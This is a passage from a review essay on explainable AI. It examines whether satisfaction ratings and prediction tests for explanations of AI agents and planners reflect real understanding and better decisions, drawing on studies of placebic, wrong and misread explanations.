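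Placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation in either study. However, Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations raised trust as much as real ones did. The system in that study recommended healthy choices.

### Explanations that point to the wrong place

Baer and colleagues varied the correctness of explanations in steps. They showed 200 participants jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve contained either a peak or a valley that decided its class, among random bumps of similar size. A colored highlight showed where to look, but not whether to look for a peak or a valley. For some groups, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so it only partly overlapped the right region.

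People practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, with accuracy on those 20 predictions as the main outcome. They also asked people to describe the pattern the AI used.

| Overlap with the right region | Accuracy (guessing gives 50 per cent) | People who described the right pattern |
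|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 69.0 per cent | 14 of 51 |
| 85 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 17 of 51 |
| 70 per cent | 54.4 per cent | 4 of 50 |
| 55 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Its interval ran from a drop of 14.8 percentage points to a rise of 1.7, so the test may have missed a real effect of mild errors. Between 70 and 55, Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points (two extra mistakes in 20) or more. They suggest that below a certain level of overlap, more errors do no more harm. But accuracy at 70 was already close to guessing, so it had little room to fall.

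People rated the explanations using five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and the researchers analyzed each statement separately. With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI works. That share fell to 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and to 37 per cent at 55 per cent overlap. People rated detail and completeness lowest. Even with fully correct explanations, fewer than 35 per cent agreed that the explanations seemed complete.

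Ratings fell from 59 to 37 per cent, a drop of 22 points with a rough 95 per cent interval of 3 to 41. On a bell curve, that is about 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 for accuracy. In both this study and the pension study, ratings moved in the right direction but less than test scores did, though neither study is large enough to show how much less.

The level of the ratings is more worrying than the size of the fall. At 55 per cent overlap, about 18 of the 48 people said they understood the AI, but nobody in that group predicted more than 15 of the 20 answers correctly. A researcher who tested only that version and relied on the ratings would have concluded that more than a third of the participants understood the AI.

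### Errors that people can notice

Ratings can fall sharply when an explanation is wrong. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024), 232 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that explained its decisions, sometimes wrongly. Errors lowered their satisfaction with the explanations, their comfort in relying on the car and their confidence in its ability. Ratings were highest with accurate explanations, lower with small errors and lowest with large ones, according to a longer account of the study in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025).

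A likely reason is that a passenger can compare what the car says with what happens on the road. People who looked at the jagged curves had no such check, although they could have learned from feedback during practice that they were doing badly. Similarly, a dispatcher would notice if the delivery robot reported that it was recharging while it drove past the charger, but not if it gave a false reason for a recharge that really happened.

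In Kaufman and Kirsh's study, the car drove identically in every condition, but people rated its driving lower when its explanations contained errors. The errors justified the change in their satisfaction ratings, but not the change in their driving ratings. The study measured only attitudes and preferences, so it doesn't show whether the errors also reduced people's understanding.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

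People may fail to notice a bad explanation because they already overestimate how much they understand. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.

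Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, movie plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. The robot's list of steps is like a recipe, but the planner's reasons for choosing those steps are more like a mechanism. People may therefore judge fairly well whether they know what the robot will do, but still overrate how well they understand why.

Researchers have proposed several causes of this illusion of understanding. One is that people who can name the parts of a system think they know how the parts work together. Someone who knows that the robot has a battery, a map and a planner may feel that they know how it plans. Another is that people have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't easily tell how far short one falls. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow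 when people mistake a shallow explanation they've been given for a deep one, which would help a placebic explanation pass as a real one.

The phrase "how it works" is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry sound. A dispatcher who agrees that an explanation made clear "how the tool works" may mean only that they can operate it.

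### Ratings before and after a test

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people who had read an AI's explanations. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Colored shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part alone online. Participants rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at several points.

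| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group rated their understanding above the middle of the scale before they had seen any explanation. Reading the explanations raised the average rating significantly, but people then got an average of only 2.66 of the eight prediction questions right online and 2.85 with a moderator. Guessing would give about 1.87, so the scores corrected for chance are 0.13 and 0.16.

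Taking the test did not lower people's ratings in either group. Online, ratings fell only after people saw their results, when 67 per cent lowered theirs by at least one point. A study that collects ratings straight after a prediction test, without telling people their scores, may therefore record inflated ratings. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only when a moderator was present. Participants with a moderator also spent longer on the explanation, about 11 minutes compared with 7. Chromik and colleagues infer that explaining something to yourself corrects overconfidence only if you put in the effort.

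Later research complicates this account, because ratings can also fall after people explain something else. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which people rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them and rated all six again. In the second experiment, ratings on a seven-point scale fell from 3.47 to 3.11 for the device people had explained and from 3.47 to 3.03 for the other five. Explaining a zipper, for example, made people less sure that they understood helicopters. Ratings of unexplained things also fell in the third experiment, which mixed devices with natural events and economic questions.

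A comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything, and their ratings also fell, by 0.19 points in the second experiment and 0.15 in the third. Perhaps people assume that a researcher who repeats a question expects a different answer, or perhaps they think harder the second time.

Chromik and colleagues had no group that rated itself repeatedly without a test, so some of the drop in ratings may have had nothing to do with the AI. But the AI probably accounts for some of it, because ratings fell by 0.87 points with a moderator and 1.11 online between exploring the explanations and seeing the results, several times the drop from copying text. Still, people may rate themselves lower after a test because they have become humbler in general or because they have found a particular gap in their understanding. Asking them to rate their understanding of something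 unrelated, such as a zipper, before and after the test would help separate these two causes.

### Reading more into an explanation than it says

Even a true and informative explanation can leave people with false beliefs if they infer more than it supports. Someone might conclude from the robot's sentence about recharging that the robot always collects the storeroom parcel first. The sentence gives no reason for that order, and with a full battery the robot could collect the parcels in either order.

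In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people and simple models that predicted disease risk. Each person saw four kinds of explanation. For each kind, they marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer", one that the explanation settled and one that it left open.

One explanation was a chart showing how the prediction would change with two measurements, such as weight and blood sugar. With this chart, 85 per cent of people judged the settled statement correctly. The open statement was that these two measurements had influenced the person's result more than any others, but the chart doesn't show whether they had. People judged such open statements best with a different kind of explanation, which described the smallest change that would alter the result. Even then, only 39 per cent correctly answered "cannot infer", compared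 with 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

The chart and a ranking of the most important measurements got the best ratings for being easy to understand and sufficiently detailed. People were also best at judging statements that the explanation settled with these two, but they recognized the limits of both significantly less often than the limits of the smallest-change explanation. High ratings therefore went with better reading of what an explanation contained, but also with more false conclusions about what it left out. With two of the four kinds of explanation, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognized that the explanation didn't support one.

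In *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi tried to correct such conclusions. They first interviewed nine people about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change as one fact about them varied. All nine took the shape or steepness of a curve as a sign of how much that fact had contributed to the current score. Seeing an explanation that did show contributions often failed to change their minds, and some thought it confirmed their reading of the curves.

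The online study had 316 participants. Some saw the curves, and others saw bars showing how much each fact had contributed. Each person answered ten questions, and for six of them the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". One group had only the explanation and a short note. A second had practiced with a chatbot that told them when their questions went beyond the explanation. A third had practiced with a chatbot that also showed them an explanation that could answer the question. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test.

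| Unanswerable questions that people recognized | Bars | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7 per cent | 16.4 per cent |
| Chatbot that stated the limits | 49.7 per cent | 34.3 per cent |
| Chatbot that also gave another explanation | 65.7 per cent | 60.6 per cent |

People also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they hadn't merely learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not change significantly. Arguably they shouldn't have, since everyone was rating the same bars or curves.

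People who had heard about the limits of the bars rated them as significantly less detailed than other people did, but recognized far more of the unanswerable questions. A researcher who used ratings of detail to choose between the two conditions would have picked the one that left people with more false beliefs.

### Were satisfaction scales ever meant to catch this?

A defender of satisfaction scales could reply that none of this counts against the scales. Hoffman and colleagues designed theirs to record how well people feel they understand a system, and gave experts a separate checklist for judging the explanation itself. Baer and colleagues also say their adapted statements record people's judgments, not demonstrated ability. Someone who can't tell that an explanation is false can honestly report being satisfied with it.

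This defense of the scale is fair for wrong explanations but weaker for empty ones, because people need no hidden knowledge to notice that a text only repeats the answer. Several of Hoffman's statements also go beyond feelings, such as whether the explanation makes clear how the tool works or helps people decide when to trust it. A placebic explanation does neither. But Shymanski and colleagues wrote their own statements, so their study is only indirect evidence about Hoffman's scale.

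The reply doesn't justify using satisfaction as evidence of understanding, as Krarup and colleagues did with their contrastive explanations of warehouse plans. If the scale was never meant to detect false or empty content, a high score can't show that the content was true or informative. The reply also weakens Hoffman and colleagues' proposal that satisfying explanations lead to better mental models. In the study of jagged curves, many people said they understood an AI whose answers they could barely predict.

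### What a planning version would look like

None of these experiments tested whether people understood an agent's plan. Choosing a pension age, sorting a curve and judging a loan are single decisions. The chess puzzles and simulated drives involve sequences of actions, but the chess players were learning to solve puzzles themselves and the passengers took no test of understanding. An empty explanation of a plan may be easier to notice, because people can see the steps it repeats, or harder, because a plan gives them more to read and each step can look sensible by itself.

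A planning version could show everyone the delivery robot's plan for this morning and vary only the explanation. The test would then describe a new situation, in which the robot is in the storeroom with 4 units of charge and someone cancels the laboratory parcel.

| Group | What the robot says | What a reader would predict |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | The explanation gives no guidance |
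| Placebic | "I recharge after the first parcel because my plan includes a recharge at that point." | The explanation gives no guidance |
| Informative | "I recharge after the first parcel because I could not otherwise reach the second." | It returns straight to the desk, which is right |
| Wrong | "I recharge whenever I have less than half my battery." | It goes to the charger, which is wrong |

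The wrong explanation is useful because it leads people to a particular mistake. If people given it choose the charger much more often than people given no explanation, they have understood and believed a false account, which you couldn't tell from a low score alone. The full study would need many such situations, drawn from several plans, and the planner could supply the right answers. It should also include some questions that the explanation can't settle, with "cannot tell" as an option.

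People would rate their understanding after reading the explanation and again after the test, but before learning their scores. Otherwise the scores might influence their ratings, as may have happened in the pension study. With about 175 people in each group, the study could detect a difference in ratings of 0.3 standard deviations. To claim that ratings were the same for informative and placebic explanations, the researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference they would treat as no difference.

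## Does passing one test predict passing another, or using the agent well?

Predicting what an agent will do, noticing its bad plans and using it well at work are separate abilities, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others. Researchers who find that an explanation improves prediction usually hope it will also improve the other two.

### A robot that assumes its battery is full

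Suppose a software fault makes the delivery robot's planner assume the battery is full every morning. With 10 units, going to the storeroom first is as good as going to the laboratory first, and this planner happens to choose the laboratory. This works until one morning the battery has only 8 units and the robot runs out of power on the way from the laboratory to the charger.

A receptionist who has watched the robot set off for the laboratory every day will correctly predict that it will do so again, but if she never checks the battery, she won't see that the plan will fail. An engineer from another building, who knows the corridors and the battery but has never seen this robot, can spot the problem by reading the plan. But if he had to predict the route beforehand, he would wrongly say the storeroom, because only that direction works.

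The engineer would do much better on a prediction test if the planner had no fault. He would again work out which route makes sense, and this time the robot would take it. He could get full marks by solving the delivery problem himself, without knowing anything about how the planner works.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) use "failure" for a bad decision that the user can see and "fault" for the mistaken reasoning behind it. The robot had its fault all month, but the fault didn't cause a failure until the battery was low, so the receptionist could have predicted every trip before then without learning of the fault.

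Their study also suggests that finding faults depends on how people review an explanation, as well as on what it contains. People who knew a strategy game looked for faults in the reasoning of an agent that played it. Everyone could see the game and a full explanation of the agent's reasoning, but one group also followed a structured review, asking of each decision what should have happened, what did happen and why. On average, people in that group were almost six times as likely as the others to find a given fault.

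### Testing people where the agent acts unexpectedly

In simple tasks, people may need only common sense to predict an agent. In the 2018 paper *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, 82 people compared explanations of an agent's behavior and tended to prefer those that covered its whole strategy. The paper suggests that explanations of a single action may have seemed trivial because the best action was usually obvious.

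Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested people's predictions in a case where common sense would mislead them. Their agent had learned to reach a goal in a small four-room world. It usually succeeded when it started in the room where it had trained, but usually failed when it started in the room used for the test. After watching ten videos of the agent, people saw it in the test room and picked what it did next from three more videos. One showed the agent's real behavior, another a program that always succeeded, and the third a program that failed in a visibly different way.

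| Videos that people had watched | Right answers | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs from the usual room | 4 per cent | −0.44 |
| Runs containing the agent's most decisive moments | 15 per cent | −0.28 |
| Runs continued from many different places | 36 per cent | 0.05 |

Each group had only ten people, but random guessing is unlikely to produce scores this far below chance. People probably chose the successful video. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. People who saw the varied videos avoided that mistake but could only guess.

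In another task, apparently with different participants, people had to say whether the agent would reach its goal, which is closer to finding errors. The varied videos gave no significant advantage here (69 per cent right, against 63 and 64 per cent for the other groups). Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have been right about 75 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups.

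Language models can make the same assumption. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, a model from 2023, explain and predict the behavior of agents in a simulated rescue. Some agents cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. For each kind of agent, the researchers tested 20 moments when both kinds would take the same action but follow it with different ones.

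| What GPT-4 knew about the agent | Right about agents that rescued at once | Right about agents that explored first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the situation and the task | 80 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Examples of its past actions | 80 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Rules that approximated its decision | 85 per cent | 90 per cent |

A test using only the agents that rescued at once would have made the three kinds of information look about equally useful. Only the agents that explored first showed that the rules added to what GPT-4 already assumed.

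### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

The clearest comparison of the two abilities comes from a study of single predictions rather than plans. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (its size and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw how much weight the model gave each fact, while others saw only its predictions. The two-fact and eight-fact versions gave the same rounded predictions on the apartments used for the main comparisons, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

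In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had strange layouts. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. The researchers used the gap between people's own estimates and the model's to measure how well they corrected the mistake.

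People who could see the two-fact model's weights predicted it best. But people who could see either model's weights corrected the strange apartment's price less than those who couldn't. The table shows the result for that apartment in all four experiments.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes (p = .003) |
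| 2 | 750 | Prices at a tenth of the New York level | Yes (p < .001) |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated all the prices before they heard of the model | No significant difference (p = .847) |
| 4 | 800 | Nobody had to predict the model, and some people got a warning about the layout | Yes without the warning (p < .001), no significant difference with it (p = .996) |

People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model on ordinary apartments, and they were also among the groups that corrected the mistake less. So worse prediction didn't always go with better correction, and a researcher couldn't have inferred how well a group corrected the mistake from how well it predicted the model.

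Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that its price would be lower than it was. That guess stayed on the screen while they gave their own estimate, and may have pulled the estimate down towards a realistic figure. If so, their false belief about the model made their predictions of its price less accurate but helped them correct its error.

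The other explanation is that the weights distracted people from the layout. The fourth experiment supports this. Nobody in it guessed the model's prediction, yet people who saw the weights still corrected the model less, until a warning drew their attention to the bathrooms. A planner that displays the cost of every step could distract people from a locked door in the same way.

Being better at predicting the model's output didn't help people use it on ordinary apartments either. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's answers. But people who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model without its weights.

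These comparisons are between groups, so they don't show whether the people who predicted the model well were good at correcting it. All the strange apartments also exposed the same flaw, the high value the model put on extra bathrooms. But in the fourth experiment, people who got no warning showed the same effect on a second, even stranger apartment, so the results are still good evidence that an explanation can help with one task and hurt with another.

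### Two tests for the same person

A literature search in late 2026 found no study of a planner, robot or other sequential agent that gave the same people both a prediction test and an error-finding test on the agent's plan. Many studies combine one test with ratings. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for instance, people predicted what a group of agents would do and rated the explanations. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), the 70 participants mainly had to say what had caused an agent to fail, and the study also covered satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

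Some studies also have people compare agents. In *RACCER* (2023), participants predicted ten actions by one agent, then ten by another, and then compared the two. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested how well people understood the strategies of three *Pacman* agents, and then had them choose which of two agents should play on their behalf to reach a particular goal. Choosing the right agent for a job is a useful skill, but someone can do it without being able to find an error in a particular plan.

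The rescue study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Its 29 participants, all university students, predicted an agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. They also marked anything false or illogical in the explanation, so they were looking for errors in the text rather than in the agent's plan. With explanations based on the approximate rules, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and 14 times as high as with explanations based on past actions.

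Participants showed no such success at finding false statements. The odds that they would mark an explanation as containing an error were 1.6 times as high when it did contain one, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors. But the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.25 to 10, so participants could have been hopeless at this or quite good. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether the people who predicted well were better at spotting errors.

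In the study of jagged curves, Baer and colleagues had people predict a simulated classifier's outputs and then describe its rule. Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, 23 got at least 16 of 20 predictions right. Among those 23, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 said they had found no pattern. Only 2 of the other 28 described the right rule, so individuals' ability to predict the classifier was clearly related to their ability to describe its rule.

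Describing the rule and predicting the classifier's answers were less closely related when the highlight was slightly misplaced. In that group, 17 people described the right rule, but only 8 of them reached 16 correct predictions. Some of the mismatch may come from the measures, since people can struggle to put a pattern into words, and the researchers could count a brief mention of "peaks" as correct. Even so, a high prediction score alone didn't show that someone knew why the classifier chose its answers. Similarly, in the visual-explanation study of planning with trucks and airplanes, some people got nearly every question about a correction right but still failed to fix their own plan.

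### From predicting an AI to deciding with it

People who use an agent at work make their own decisions and can ignore its explanations. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a prediction test carry over to such decisions. Their simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

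In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations of both kinds, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: right answers | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Predicting the AI: trust out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
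| Predicting the AI: preferred by | 62 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Judging the meals: right answers when the AI was right | 78 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Judging the meals: right answers when the AI was wrong | 63 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Judging the meals: trust out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging the meals: preferred by | 37 per cent | 63 per cent |

The prediction test did not indicate that similar meals would help people overrule the AI when it was wrong. Preference and trust also reversed between the experiments. People who predicted the AI's answers favored the similar meals, while people who judged the meals themselves favored the ingredients, even though the ingredients made them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

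Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. A prediction test forces people to study the explanation, and people found the ingredient lists more demanding. When they had their own decision to make, they could skip that work and accept the AI's recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. If so, thinking aloud, one of the methods in Hoffman and colleagues' battery, can change the behavior researchers want to observe. But the participants in the follow-up were mostly graduate students, not online workers, which could also explain the difference.

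The study is better evidence about ratings than about prediction scores. It compared only two explanations, and they tied on the prediction test, so it couldn't show whether an explanation that scored higher on that test would also work better in use. The prediction test was also poor. People knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75 per cent by assuming that the AI was always right, but they averaged 64 per cent. When the AI's explanation was wrong, they got only about 40 per cent right. A better prediction test might have separated the two explanations.

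Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. The literature search found no replication by another team from 2024 to 2026.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) provides a less direct comparison. It tested explanations called anchors, which are short rules giving the facts that were enough to produce the AI's answer. In another team's earlier research, anchors had helped people predict a model's answers more quickly and accurately. In this study, 300 people judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third had no AI, a third saw the AI's answer, and a third saw its answer with an anchor.

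The AI's answer improved people's judgments of income, but adding the anchor gave no significant further gain (p = .28). Accuracy in judging reoffending didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. Only 14 of the 200 people who had an AI were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those had seen no explanation. The study found no clear sign that success on the earlier prediction test carried over to better decisions, though with 50 people per group for each kind of judgment, it could have missed a small benefit.

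Almost no studies have examined this question for planners. Some of the planning studies found that explanations improved people's plans, but they had no prediction scores to compare with those gains. Gyevnar and Towers propose measures of both prediction and teamwork, and a study that used them together could make such a comparison.

### Proxy tests as a filter

Proxy tests are still useful. Buçinca and colleagues admit that trials with realistic tasks take a lot of time and money and could slow research down. A team with many possible explanations can't run a full trial of each, so it needs a quicker, less expensive way to choose which ones to try.

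A prediction test can be a useful filter even if it is often wrong. Suppose a team has 20 explanations, of which 4 would help dispatchers. The test passes 3 of those 4, along with 4 of the 16 that wouldn't help. The team then runs 7 trials instead of 20, and those trials include 3 useful explanations, compared with an average of 1.4 if it had picked 7 at random. However, the team loses the fourth useful explanation, because nobody will test it again.

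How often this happens matters more than how many useless explanations get through, because the later trial can catch those. Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict an AI a minimal requirement. They argue that if an explanation doesn't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, where they have no other knowledge to fall back on, it is unlikely to improve real decisions. That seems plausible when people must anticipate the agent, for example to stay out of a robot's way, but less so when they only have to check its work. An explanation that links each step of a plan to the evidence for it might help people catch errors without making the next plan any easier to predict. In the apartment study, choosing displays by a prediction test would have favored the one that showed two weights, which made people less likely to correct the model's big mistake.

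Some researchers want to reduce the effort of screening explanations further by replacing people with programs. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* compared simulated users with real ones on the same tasks. The simulation found 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Seven of them also appeared among real users, and 13 appeared among the better-scoring half of those users. None was reversed in real users. This supports using simulations to decide which explanations to test on people. But the people did the same simplified tasks as the programs, so the result doesn't show that the performance of either would predict success in real use.

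Language models may be less dependable stand-ins. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared models with published data on when people rely on an AI's answer. In one version of the test, the most accurate model misjudged the effect of a question's subject by an average of 8.3 percentage points, compared with an expected error of 3.5 points from repeating the study with new people. A model with an error that large could easily rank two similar explanations in the wrong order.

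Another easy step is to check how much explanations could improve performance on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two studies of people making decisions with an AI and found that this potential improvement differed greatly between tasks. It recommends running a pilot without explanations. If dispatchers already catch 19 of 20 faulty routes without an explanation, even a perfect one can raise their hit rate by only 5 percentage points.

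The trial that follows the filter must also resemble real use. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) sets conditions for this in language tasks, and they apply fairly easily to plans. People must have a reason to want the AI's output and act on it, the inputs must be realistic, and the task must not be so quick and easy that nobody needs an AI. Choosing a robot's next move from a list fails the first condition. Approving the robot's route for the morning meets it, but if the route is only seven steps round a single corridor, the task may be too easy to need an AI.
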